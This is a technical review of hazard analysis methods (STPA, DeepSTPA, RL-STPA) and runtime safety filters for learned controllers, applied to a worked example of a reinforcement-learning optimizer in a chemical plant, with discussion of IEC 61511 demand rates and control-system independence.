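The test needs a simulator that includes trips, so that the other readings are consistent with each situation. Engineers could vary the feed from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points and the reactor temperature from normal to 10 °C above normal in steps of 1 °C. That makes 21 × 11 = 231 runs. The hypothesis is right if the water setpoint falls with the feed at every temperature, and wrong, at least for the conditions tested, if the setpoint stays high whenever the reactor is hot.

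Senczyszyn and colleagues likewise use experiments to find loss scenarios instead of deriving them from the control structure. They test a simulated delivery drone under disturbances including noisy sensors, delayed readings and wind of up to 40 mph. They say such tests can reveal statistical links between conditions and unsafe behavior, but cannot fully explain the network's decisions.

Many safety measures require only a known link between a condition and an unsafe action. Knowing that the optimizer cuts the water after a trip is enough to justify blocking the cut in the DCS. The link is less useful for correcting the optimizer itself, which would require adding trips to the simulator, retraining the network and repeating the earlier tests. Modified forms of STPA, such as the one in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong et al., 2023), are intended to trace root causes inside the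 network.

### Trials in the process industries

In *System theory based hazard analysis applied to the process industry*, Rodríguez and Díaz tried STPA on chemical reactors that use cooling water. They found its four types of unsafe control action too coarse for a valve that moves continuously, so they added "more" and "less". Their simplest case was a polymerization reactor with two feeds and a cooling valve. Each of the three flows could be as desired, too high, too low or absent, which gave 4³ = 64 combinations. The 18 hazardous combinations all had both reactants flowing and too little or no cooling.

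The table also lists the safe combinations, and Rodríguez and Díaz use them to suggest responses, such as closing the reactant feeds when cooling is lost. But the entries don't include amounts. The table marks "more" cooling as safe even with more of both reactants. In the example plant, a feed of 110% with a water supply of 102% would fit that description but still leave the trip short of water. The table also leaves out the material already in the reactor, which keeps reacting after the feeds close.

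The tables grow quickly. A reactor with five controllers, each with three possible actions, needed 3⁵ = 243 rows. The optimizer's six setpoints, also with three actions each, would need 729 rows before the team added any other conditions. Rodríguez and Díaz also left operators and alarms for later work, so their analysis could not have found a conflict like the one over the water setpoint.

They compared STPA with HAZOP on an oil vaporizer and generally found that STPA gave more information. However, using the HAZOP guideword "other than", they identified the possibility of water in the oil, which their STPA did not cover. They suggest adding such a case to STPA as a new hazard. This is evidence against the handbook's claim that, in all the comparisons so far, STPA found every scenario that older methods found. Sultana, Okoh and colleagues (2019), in *Hazard analysis*, compared the two methods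 on ship-to-ship transfer of liquefied natural gas and concluded that the methods complement each other, but warned that this was a single case.

The fertilizer-plant comparison is more favorable to STPA. The STPA team that found the missing valve shutoff was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well. Both teams had experts with more than ten years of experience in their method. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions, but Leveson's account does not include the number of recommendations from the STPA team, so it is hard to compare how much follow-up work the two studies created.

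### The NRC's trials

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examined STPA because it expected to review STPA analyses from nuclear companies. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports on 11 sessions with 59 of the agency's staff, including inspectors, engineers and specialists in probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents will happen.

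In the workshops, randomly assigned groups of two to eight people applied STPA to two real nuclear systems. Both had flaws that the original designers and reviewers had missed or considered only superficially, but the participants did not know this. Every group found real flaws. Teams of about four or more gave the most consistent results. Participants considered an expert facilitator important.

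The trial had no comparison group using another method on the same systems, so some of the success may be due to fresh reviewers. All the systems had flaws, so the trial could not measure how many false alarms STPA raises on a sound design. Thomas, who led the trial, also co-wrote the handbook.

The NRC staff saw STPA as a useful complement to their existing reviews but had doubts about relying on it. They were most concerned about an application that lacks backup equipment of a different design and rests its safety case largely on the claim that STPA has found all significant hazards. The quality of an analysis depends on the team's skill, which the agency had no criteria for judging. The staff were also unsure what further evidence would show that a design meets the constraints STPA produces. For a learned optimizer, this evidence would have to come largely from testing or from checks outside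 the network.

*Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a Nuclear Facility* (Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger case study from 2023, in which a team met weekly for five months to analyze a digital reactor protection system, mostly using documents from a withdrawn reactor design. One of the unsafe control actions was an operator bypassing a trip function while the plant still needed it. The team presumed that operators had to make certain checks before raising power, but could not find the checks or the reasons for them in the documents. Though extensive, the documents did not explain enough about why operators act as they do. The staff also concluded that short, intensive sessions would have built their skills better than weekly meetings.

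An STPA team for the example plant would probably find the same gap. The P&IDs, the diagrams of the plant's pipes and instruments, show that an operator can override the optimizer, but not when operators do so. The team would have to ask the operators when they switch the optimizer off, what they check before they reset a trip, and whether they switch the optimizer back on before or after the reset.

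## Attempts to adapt STPA to learned controllers

An ordinary STPA can show that the learned optimizer must not cut the cooling water after a trip, but it does little to explain why the network would do so. Some researchers have therefore added the training process to the analysis, and others have replaced part of the reasoning with simulation tests. Two studies for the US Air Force took a simpler approach and analyzed the equipment and people around the network. Almost all of this work concerns vehicles and aircraft.

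### The published studies up to 2023

For the survey in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for STPA, or the accident model behind it, together with "machine learning", "learning enabled systems" or "robotics & autonomous systems". They found 144 papers. Of these, 59 did more than mention STPA in passing, and 31 of those 59 combined the two subjects.

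Eleven of the 31 papers concern road vehicles and five concern ships. The rest include papers on robots, drones, a crane and a smart television. None of the 31 covers a process plant. This may be partly due to the search terms, which would have missed a plant study whose abstract mentioned "neural network" but not "machine learning".

Fourteen papers used STPA without modification. Most of the other 17 combined it with another method, such as fault trees, or extended it to security or privacy. Only two papers, both on road vehicles, modeled the system's development as well as its operation, and none divided a learned model into smaller parts. Qi and colleagues consider both gaps important because a learned component may fail due to its data, training or architecture, and watching the system run won't reveal that root cause. The example plant's optimizer fits this argument because it was trained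 without trips.

### DeepSTPA and the braking comparison

Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, which extends the control structure in two ways. It adds the stages of the model's life, from preparing the training environment to deployment, and treats the developers' decisions at each stage as control actions. It also treats the network's layers as separate functions.

In the example Qi and colleagues published, a network trained with reinforcement learning controls a car's automatic emergency brake. The network estimates the total future reward of each possible action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Qi and colleagues list five unsafe control actions.

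| Unsafe control action | Where it arises |
|---|---|
| The developer designs an incomplete reward | Preparing the training environment |
| The developer chooses wrong training settings | Training |
| The agent does not give the correct braking signal | Operation |
| A layer condenses the camera image too much and loses information | Inside the network |
| The estimated reward of the chosen action differs from the true maximum | Inside the network |

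An ordinary STPA would easily find the missing braking signal but, according to Qi and colleagues, would miss the developers' two errors because its control structure does not include the developers.

The DeepSTPA paper compares its method with another team's STPA of an emergency brake on six attributes. It rates the coverage of hazards and causes as partial for STPA and comprehensive for DeepSTPA, which also took more time and was more complex. The paper does not count the hazards each method found or check whether the additional entries predicted failures of a real or simulated brake. A larger diagram contains more control actions, so it will nearly always produce more entries. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that DeepSTPA makes a system safer.

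The two directions are not equally useful for a plant. The entries about layers describe why the network gives a wrong signal, so they are loss scenarios in the handbook's terms. They also depend heavily on the type of network. The optimizer, for example, has no layer that condenses an image. For the error in the estimated reward, Qi and colleagues recommend measures such as more varied training data and better-shaped rewards. These are sensible ways to train an agent, but a review team could confirm that the engineers had followed them all without learning whether the optimizer cuts the water after a trip.

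The entries about developers transfer well, especially if the team writes them in full, with a context and a hazard. For the example plant, two might be:

- The training engineers leave trips out of the simulator's scenarios when the optimizer will keep writing setpoints after a trip. [H-1]
- The training engineers set the discount factor to 0.99 per minute when the light gas takes 12 hours or more to build up. [H-3]

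The second entry matters because 12 hours is 720 steps, and 0.99⁷²⁰ is about 0.0007. A $1 million penalty for opening the relief valve would therefore count as only about $700 when the optimizer chose the moves that led to it.

A team can write such entries without a new method, because the example plant's control structure already includes the training engineers. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) does this for software built on language models, treating the data scientists' changes to a model as the control action and checking them against STPA's types of unsafe control action. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, including one based on reinforcement learning, and found that its main concepts and steps needed only a few adaptations.

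### A neural pilot behind a runtime filter

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a planned flight test in which a neural network would steer one aircraft into formation behind another flown by a human pilot. A runtime filter sits between the network and the aircraft it controls. If a command would bring the two aircraft too close together or take the network-controlled aircraft out of the test range, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe command.

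A separate monitor and a safety pilot on board provide two more layers of protection. The monitor hands control to the pilot if quantities such as airspeed or the angle of the wings to the airflow leave their limits, and the pilot can take over at any time. The arrangement closely resembles the example plant, with the filter in place of the DCS limits and the monitor in place of the trip.

The upper level of the control structure shows the ground station, the two aircraft and other air traffic. The lower level shows the inside of the network-controlled aircraft, with 17 signals between the network, the filter, the monitor, the crew and the airframe. Six of these signals resulted from the STPA, including one that shows the pilot the network's status.

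Hobbs and colleagues published tables for seven of these signals and for the messages from the lead aircraft. The tables contain about 69 unsafe control actions and 86 requirements.

| Source | Unsafe control actions | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 4 | 5 |
| Runtime filter | 5 | 16 |
| Messages from the lead aircraft | 42 | 42 |
| Sensors, selector switch, monitor and pilot | 18 | 23 |
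| Total | 69 | 86 |

The totals depend on how finely the analysts divide the system. The lead aircraft has so many entries because Hobbs and colleagues listed items such as its position, airspeed and remaining fuel separately. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, found 73 unsafe control actions for a remotely piloted model airliner with no learned controller.

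One of the four entries for the network covers every dangerous command it could give, from a collision course to a maneuver that injures the pilot. The only cause given is training that ignored safety constraints, and the requirement is to train with suitable penalties, with the filter in place, or both. The other three entries concern missing or mistimed commands and unrecorded data. Hobbs and colleagues thus focused on the filter, whose possible faults an engineer can list, instead of trying to explain the network's decisions.

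Most of the filter's 16 requirements concern its surroundings. Its inputs must be plausible, its output must arrive in time, and it must use the same units as the equipment it commands. One requirement covers a crew member who switches the filter off and then on again when the aircraft is already too close to the other one. The same could happen in the example plant if an engineer disables the DCS line water ≥ 0.94 × feed for a pump test and the optimizer lowers the supply to 60% at full feed. When the engineer enables the line again, the setpoint jumps to 94%, but the pump needs time to follow. Following Hobbs and colleagues, the screen should warn the engineer of the violation before the line comes back on.

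The filter enforces only the conditions its designers wrote into it. It does not account for the turbulent wake of the lead aircraft, so the analysis leaves the wake to the safety pilot. The DCS line in the example plant similarly omits the light gas, which can build up while the line is satisfied. But the safety pilot only has to watch a short, planned test in daylight and good weather, while a plant operator would have to watch the optimizer for about 8,000 hours a year.

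Hobbs and colleagues also added "soft safety constraints" to STPA. The aircraft should meet these conditions, but nothing strictly enforces them, because a brief violation does little harm and the risk grows with time. For example, crossing the wake quickly may be acceptable, but staying in it is not. This idea suits slow processes. In the example plant, the recycle may take more than a third of the condensed liquid for an hour, but not for a day. The team could penalize exceeding this limit in training and set an alarm to sound after, say, three hours above it.

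### The analysis before a real flight

On July 25, 2023, agents trained by machine learning controlled an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, during a three-hour flight, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, a set of slides by Bowers and Thomas, describes the STPA that the test team carried out before the flight. The analysis took three sessions of four, five and two days, and the first two included training in the method.

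The team assumed that the AI "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards around it would be sufficient. This let them skip the part of STPA that is hardest for a neural network, which is working out why the agent might give a bad command. The assumption also makes the analysis stricter, because it does not count good training as a safeguard.

One of the analysis's three findings was that the aircraft's command limiters clipped the agent's roll, vertical acceleration and throttle commands separately, so they could not block a dangerous combination of permitted commands. The limiters also ignored past commands, so the agent could have made the aircraft oscillate more and more widely. The example plant has the same two problems if its DCS only clamps each setpoint separately.

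Another finding was that the testers could not easily change the altitude and airspeed limits at which the aircraft automatically disabled the agent, so they could test this function only by flying up to the real limits. A DCS limit can be designed to avoid this problem. If engineers can temporarily raise the water condition from 0.94 × feed to 1.00 × feed, they can run the plant at full feed with 96% water and check that the DCS raises the supply to 100%, without the plant going below the real limit.

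The remote pilot also had no direct indication of what the agent was doing, and the "autonomy mode" display did not always mean that the agent was in control. In the example plant, a display showing the source of the current water setpoint would have made the conflict between the operator and the optimizer visible at once.

Bowers and Thomas judge the safeguards effective but imperfect. The design was already fixed, so the team had to handle some problems through test procedures. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the STPA during design. The slides do not include the total number of unsafe control actions. The successful flight is not strong evidence for the analysis, since an agent that behaved well would not have needed the safeguards.

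### RL-STPA and its perturbation tests

In RL-STPA, the method used in the delivery-drone tests mentioned earlier, Senczyszyn and colleagues keep STPA's first step, defining losses and hazards. One hazard is the drone coming within 0.25 m of an obstacle. They omit the usual control structure because the network turns sensor readings directly into actions and has no separate parts to draw. Instead, they divide the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They train the agent on the whole mission for 20 million time steps but test each phase separately.

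The published tests concern obstacle avoidance. Senczyszyn and colleagues list four unsafe actions, one for each STPA type. For example, the drone may fail to avoid an obstacle at all, or not swerve far enough. In each test, the drone starts in front of a tree and has to reach a point on the other side. They run the test 20 times at each wind speed, count the successes and inspect the flight paths.

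The last column below adds the highest failure rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence. With no failures in 20 runs, that rate p satisfies (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

| Wind speed | Successes in 20 runs | Success rate | Highest failure rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 20 | 100% | 14% |
| 2.25 m/s | 20 | 100% | 14% |
| 4.5 m/s | 19 | 95% | 22% |
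| 9 m/s | 11 | 55% | 65% |
| 18 m/s | 8 | 40% | 78% |

The success rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to swerves of the wrong size.

The study concludes that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles do not vary in size. Twenty runs are far too few to support this. Demonstrating a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure. The flight paths also contradict the conclusion. Even in calm air, the drone came closer than 0.25 m to the tree, which the study defines as a hazard, but the study counted these runs as successes because the drone did not crash.

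The tests were still useful for finding a weakness. Senczyszyn and colleagues decided to train the drone in increasingly strong wind, with 3 million time steps at each level, and to penalize flying too close to obstacles. The paper omits the results, but Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) report in a set of slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, that training with wind raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. If each rate again comes from 20 runs, the increase from 11 to 19 successes is unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike the paper, the slides show the drone keeping its minimum separation in the baseline test.

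RL-STPA replaces reasoning about causes with testing, which makes sense for a network whose logic nobody can read. The case for giving up the control structure is weaker. Hobbs and colleagues and the XQ-58A team both drew one with the network as a single box, which let them find missing signals and a misleading display. Testing the drone alone cannot reveal a conflict between the drone and its operator, like the one over the water setpoint in the example plant.

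*STPA-RL* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to help the analyst rather than adapting STPA to learned controllers. An agent operates simulated platform screen doors, the barriers between a station platform and the track, and the software records the sequences of actions that end in a hazard.

### Testing a plant that has no mission phases

A drone's mission can be divided into phases, but a continuous plant may run for months at nearly the same conditions, so time is a poor way to divide the optimizer's task. The team could divide it by plant state instead, including rare states.

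| Plant state | Length of a test run | The run fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | 32 hours | Water falls below 0.94 × feed, or pressure exceeds 7 bar |
| Morning increase from 80% to 100% feed | Until all loops settle | The feed rises before the water does |
| After a trip | Until the reactor is cool | The water setpoint falls below 100% |
| Restart after a trip | Until the feed is back to normal | The feed returns before the water supply does |
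| Operator switches the optimizer back on | One hour | A setpoint jumps |

A plant run has no natural end, such as reaching the far side of a tree, so the team has to choose its length. They chose 32 hours because the pressure takes about that long to complete 95% of the rise caused by the light gas.

The failure criteria refer to the hazards instead of the accidents. A run counts as a failure if the reactor stays at its setpoint but the water supply is too low for the trip. If Senczyszyn and colleagues had scored their drone this way, fewer of the runs in calm air would have counted as successes.

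The optimizer is easier to analyze than the drone in one respect. Its six setpoints are explicit commands that the DCS records every minute. "Obstacle avoidance" describes behavior rather than a command from the drone's network, so an analyst has to judge from the flight path whether the action took place.

Senczyszyn and colleagues also propose slow actuators and fog as disturbances, although they report results only for wind and the arrangement of trees. The plant needs its own disturbances, so the team might vary the water temperature, condenser fouling, the error in the feed meter and the age of the measurements. Five levels of each give 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 3,125 across the five plant states. Running each combination 300 times would take 937,500 simulations, or about 11 days on 100 computers if each simulation takes 100 seconds.

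The optimizer has no random element, so if the simulator has none either, 300 repeats of a run give the same information as one. The team has to vary the starting conditions and the measurement noise in proportions that match the real plant.

A limit such as "safe in winds of up to 4.5 m/s" works for a drone because it can stay on the ground in stronger winds, but a continuous plant has to keep running in hot weather. If the optimizer passes its tests only with cooling water below 26 °C, the DCS has to take over with safe fixed setpoints whenever the water is warmer. This handover would usually happen on hot afternoons, when the plant has the least spare cooling capacity. It therefore belongs in the table as another plant state with its own test runs.

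## Whether limits on outputs make the controller's inner workings irrelevant

Testing the optimizer in every plant state takes a great deal of simulation, most of which would be unnecessary if the optimizer's outputs could do no harm. The optimizer acts on the example plant only through its six setpoints. If the DCS passed on only safe setpoints, and an independent SIS shut the reactor down when something still went wrong, a mistake inside the network could reduce production but could not cause an accident. A hazard review would then have no reason to examine the network's inner workings. The XQ-58A team came close to this position when it assumed that the AI could do anything and examined only the safeguards.

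The argument for relying on output limits does not depend on good training, still holds after engineers retrain the network, and applies equally to a human operator. But it works only in a plant where every permitted setpoint is safe, the safety instrumented system (SIS) seldom has to act, and the optimizer cannot weaken the SIS.

### Every permitted output has to be safe

Suppose the DCS clamps allow a feed of up to 110% and a cooling-water supply down to 85%. Over the years, deposits in the jacket have reduced its maximum heat removal from 150% to 120% of the heat the reactor normally produces.

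| Feed | Water supply | Heat given off | Most heat the jacket can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110% | 100% | 110% | 120% |
| 100% | 85% | 100% | 102% |
| 110% | 85% | 110% | 102% |

An engineer who tested each clamp separately would approve both, but together they allow the reactor to overheat. Narrowing either clamp would prevent this, but raising the minimum water supply to 92% would waste pumping energy whenever the feed is low, and lowering the maximum feed to 102% would reduce production. A joint limit, water ≥ feed/1.2, would prevent overheating without either drawback.

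That limit only keeps the reactor at its setpoint. After a trip, the jacket has to remove 1.41 times the normal heat, so the factor in the earlier condition, water ≥ 0.94 × feed, is 1.41 divided by the jacket's capacity. The deposits raise this factor to 1.18. At the design water flow, the feed would then have to stay below 85%, but the DCS line with the old factor still permits full feed with 94% water. The alarm on the jacket valve would reveal the problem, because the valve would be 83% open at normal conditions instead of 67%.

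SIS design already has to account for joint hazards. IEC 61511, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, requires the SIS specification to define process states that are safe individually but hazardous when they occur together. Its example is several vessels releasing gas into one flare at the same time.

Limits also have to work over time. Let X be the set of acceptable plant states and U the set of permitted outputs. The argument requires that, from any state in X, any output in U keeps the plant in X. If so, no sequence of permitted outputs can take the plant out of X, and the network's reasoning is irrelevant to the hazards that X excludes.

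Every output in U has to be safe even in the worst state in X. After a trip, the reactor needs all the cooling water, so a fixed minimum flow would have to be 100% all year, and the optimizer could never save pumping energy. Useful limits therefore have to change with the plant's state. They also cover only the hazards that somebody wrote into X, which may not include the light gas.

### Demands on the SIS

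An optimizer can make an accident more likely without ever crossing a limit. Suppose the reactor-temperature trip acts at 5 °C above normal, and a disturbance large enough to reach it occurs once in ten years. Suppose also that disturbances become ten times rarer with every 2 °C of size. If the optimizer finds that a reactor 2 °C hotter earns more, and the clamps allow it, the trip has to act once a year. With a trip that fails once in 100 demands and no credit for the alarm, the estimated runaway frequency rises from

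0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year to 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year.

The same thing happens without learned controllers. Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a gas-fired heater whose owner cut filter maintenance from quarterly to yearly to save money. The filters clogged, and the heater tripped five times in five years, more often than its designers had assumed. Nobody had changed the trip, and staff tested it regularly.

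HSE wants control systems designed so that their failures do not place demands on the protective system at a rate its designers did not anticipate. IEC 61511 requires the SIS specification to state the assumed sources of demand and their rate. A company that installs a learned optimizer therefore has to list it as a source of demand and state its demand rate, which depends on how the network behaves.

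Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure works only when demands are rare. A single-channel trip, which has one sensor, one logic unit and one valve, may break without anyone noticing until the next test or demand. If it breaks λ times a year and staff test it every T years, its average probability of failure on demand is λT/2. A trip that fails once in 100 demands and is tested yearly therefore breaks 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years.

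At 100 demands a year, the simple calculation gives one accident a year, which is impossible if the trip breaks once in 50 years and staff repair it after each accident. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, uses a formula for the accident frequency H that remains valid at high demand rates D:

H = λ (1 − e^(−DT/2))

| Demands per year | Simple calculation | King's formula |
|---|---|---|
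| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 |

The optimizer has brought the example plant to one demand a year, which is where the standards place the boundary. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* adds a second condition, that demands come no more than twice as often as tests. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) write in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* that, above one demand a year, IEC 61511 allows engineers to use either the probability of failure on demand or the frequency of dangerous failures, but does not explain how to choose. IEC's *Corrigendum 1* (2016) states that the frequency of dangerous failures is normally appropriate.

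The choice of measure can change the design. King describes a drum in an oil and gas plant with about 22 demands a year on its high-pressure trip. Under the simple calculation, the trip needed safety integrity level 2, but the frequency calculation showed that the cheaper level 1 was enough. The probability measure also requires frequent tests when demands are frequent. In Lundteigen and colleagues' example, a single-channel trip with 20 demands a year would need a test about every ten days, which they consider unrealistic.

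The simple calculation errs on the safe side, but *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) found, by simulating a system with two parallel channels, that the usual frequency formula can underestimate the danger at demand rates between low and high. The paper recommends simulation for such cases.

Lundteigen and colleagues point out that a level 2 trip must still work after any single hardware fault only if it has more than one demand a year. If a new optimizer raises the demands on such a trip from one every two years to two a year, the company may also have to install a second sensor and a second valve.

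King's upper limit of λ holds only if the trip fails only through its own faults. In the example plant, the optimizer can also leave the trip without enough cooling water. If the optimizer causes one demand a year, and one demand in five comes when the water supply is too low, the trip fails to stop the temperature rise 0.2 times a year, which is ten times the upper limit of 0.02.

### Independence between control and SIS

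If the control system does not meet IEC 61511, the standard requires it to be separate enough from the SIS that it cannot compromise the safety functions. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes a range of arrangements, from two systems with no data connection to one processor that runs both. It reports that separate processors on a common network are becoming more common, while shared processors are still rare.

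One reason to separate control systems from safety systems is that engineers change control systems far more often. Retraining a learned optimizer adds to those changes. In some plants, one engineering workstation serves both systems, so a person who loads new weights could also reach the trip's settings unless the workstation restricts access to them.

Shared sensors are a more common problem. A sensor that belongs to a trip may not also serve the control system if its failure would cause a demand on that trip, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Kenexis' *Sharing BPCS SIS Field Equipment* (BPCS is the standard's term for the ordinary control system) illustrates the reason with a fired heater in which one transmitter measures the flow for both the flow controller and the low-flow trip. If the transmitter freezes at a reading above the setpoint, the controller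 closes the valve, and the trip does not act because it receives the same false reading.

In such a case, a single broken device is enough to cause the accident, so its failure rate has to be lower than the accident frequency the company accepts. Lundteigen and colleagues use an illustrative rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour for a transmitter, or about 0.009 a year. If the company accepts one runaway in 10,000 years, that rate is almost 90 times too high.

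For a PID loop, an engineer can easily see what happens when the shared sensor sticks. For the optimizer, they would have to work out how the network responds to one false reading among 40, in every plant state. The rule on shared devices therefore makes the network's inner workings relevant even though its outputs are bounded. The simplest solution is to exclude the trip's sensors from the optimizer's inputs. The SIS can still send information to the control system, such as a signal that a trip has occurred, because the standard permits this if it does not compromise safety.

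A trip with separate electronics still depends on cooling water. HSE counts every utility a protective system depends on as part of that system, and considers utilities such as cooling to be safety related when a reaction gives off heat. By that standard, the cooling-water pump is part of the trip, and the optimizer adjusts part of the protective system when it changes the water setpoint.

The company could let the SIS command the pump directly, so that a trip drives it to full speed regardless of the setpoint. If the pump responds quickly enough, the water setpoint before the trip matters much less. The engineers have to test how long the pump takes to reach full speed, because the reactor keeps heating up in the meantime. The SIS may be the only protection against hazards that the DCS limits miss. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, written for inspectors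 of major-hazard sites, calls for detailed inspection in such cases.

### The runtime filter

The runtime filter that Hobbs and colleagues placed behind their neural pilot finds the nearest safe output by solving this problem at every step:

u_act = argmin ‖u_des − u‖² subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, M

BCᵢ(x, u) = ∇hᵢ(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(hᵢ(x))

u_des is the controller's output, u_act is the output that reaches the plant, and x is the plant's state. The model f(x) + g(x)u predicts how fast the state will change. Each function hᵢ is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The first term in the barrier constraint BCᵢ is therefore the rate at which the plant moves toward or away from that edge. The function α increases with h and is zero at the edge.

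For reactor temperature, let x be the number of degrees above normal. Suppose the jacket is clean and the water supply is 85%, so the jacket can remove 1.28 times the normal heat. The reaction gives off that much at about 3.5 °C above normal, which makes h = 3.5 − x. If α(h) is 0.1 × h per minute, the constraint becomes

dx/dt ≤ 0.1 × (3.5 − x).

The temperature may rise by 0.35 °C a minute at the normal point, by 0.1 °C a minute when it is 1 °C from the edge, and not at all at the edge.

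The trip point of 5 °C cannot serve as the edge of the safe set, because with this much water the jacket could not bring the reactor back from there. Hobbs and colleagues give the similar example of an aircraft that is still at a permitted distance from another but is approaching too fast to avoid a collision. The safe set has to be control invariant, meaning that from every state in it, some available action keeps the system inside. Fixed clamps require every permitted output to be safe, but the filter needs just one safe output in each state.

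A filter can also enforce a joint limit. Suppose the jacket is clean and the optimizer writes a feed of 110% and a water supply of 85%. If the filter measures both in percent, the nearest pair that satisfies water ≥ 0.94 × feed is a feed of about 101% and a supply of 95%. If it measures feed in t/h and water in m³/h, the nearest pair is a feed of 90% with the water still at 85%, because 1% of the feed is only 0.2 t/h, while 1% of the water is 10 m³/h. Engineers have to choose weights for the setpoints, and a poor choice can greatly reduce production.

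The filter applies at every step, unlike a penalty in the reward. Bloor and colleagues write that process plants typically need this kind of safety during both training and operation.

### What a filter needs from the plant

The formula is reliable only if its measurements and model are accurate. If the reactor's temperature sensor reads 1 °C too low, the filter lets the true temperature reach 4.5 °C above normal, where the reaction gives off 1.37 times the normal heat, more than the jacket can remove with 85% water. Compton, Cohen and Ames (2024), in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, warn that gaps between the simple model behind a filter and the full system can lead to safety violations. They add a correction learned from many simulations of the full system and test it on a hopping robot. A filter for the example plant would have a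 similar gap if its model treated a new water setpoint as taking effect at once.

Finding the safe set is usually the hardest part. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as finding a valid h when the inputs have limits, rather than using it afterward. One method computes the largest safe set on a grid of states. With 50 points for each variable, five variables need about 300 million grid points and ten need about 10¹⁷, so the method suits a reactor better than a whole plant. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) recommends learned functions when there are many variables. This would replace the readable limit with a second network, which the review team would also have to check.

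According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), predictive filters plan a short trajectory at every step, so they don't need a large precomputed set. A plant that uses MPC already has the tools and people for this, and a review team could ask the same questions about the filter's limits and model as it would about an MPC's.

Any filter may reach a state where no output satisfies its constraints, for instance because of sensor noise or a disturbance outside the model. *FAITH* (2026) points out that the formula then does not identify the least harmful action. The designers have to specify one, which could be full cooling and no feed for the example plant.

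Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, 2021) compared four types of filter in simulation. A deliberately aggressive controller with no safety limits steered one spacecraft toward another from almost 10 km away, and the filters had to keep the approaching spacecraft below a speed limit that fell as it got closer.

| How the filter checks safety | How it intervenes | Computing time |
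|---|---|---|
| Formula for the safe set | Switches to a backup action | 1.00 |
| Formula for the safe set | Sends the nearest safe output | 3.25 |
| Simulates the backup controller for 5 seconds | Switches to the backup controller | 11.31 |
| Simulates the backup controller for 5 seconds | Sends the nearest safe output | 13.33 |

All four filters enforced the limits, but the third type switched rapidly back and forth between the two controllers, which in a plant would disturb the column and wear out valves. Computing time matters little for an optimizer that acts once a minute, so the nearest-output filters seem the better choice.

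The comparison leaves out the hardest problems of controlling a plant. The spacecraft's thrusters were strong enough that the speed limits themselves formed a valid safe set, and the study describes no sensor errors. Research on process plants has begun. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) concerns a safety gate for supervisory control of a distillation column, and *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) concerns certifying reinforcement learning for continuous processes.

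A filter can also create new behavior. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that filtering a stable controller can produce endless oscillations or leave the system stuck at an unwanted point. If the optimizer writes the same excessive feed every minute, the filter may hold the plant at the edge of its safe set for days. Any disturbance then starts from that edge, so the trip has to act more often. The DCS should therefore count the filter's interventions and alert the engineers when they become frequent.

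### How much credit a filter earns

IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction that can be claimed for an ordinary control system used as a protection layer to less than tenfold. Suppose the optimizer would write a dangerous combination five times a year. A filter that runs as ordinary DCS software leaves at least 0.5 demands a year on the trip. If the trip fails on one demand in 100, that means at least 0.005 runaways a year. Twice as many errors would produce twice as many runaways, so the network's error rate still matters.

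To claim more, the company has to design and test the filter as safety equipment. If such a filter fails dangerously once in 50 years, and staff repair it after the trip that reveals the failure, these failures lead to at most 0.02 demands a year on the trip, however often the network is wrong. The runaway frequency then stays below 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year. This figure holds only if the trip commands the cooling-water pump itself, because the error that causes the demand may also have cut the water. It also excludes errors in the filter's model and hazards missing from its constraints, which are systematic failures and have no customary rate.

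## Published hazard analyses in chemical, energy and nuclear plants

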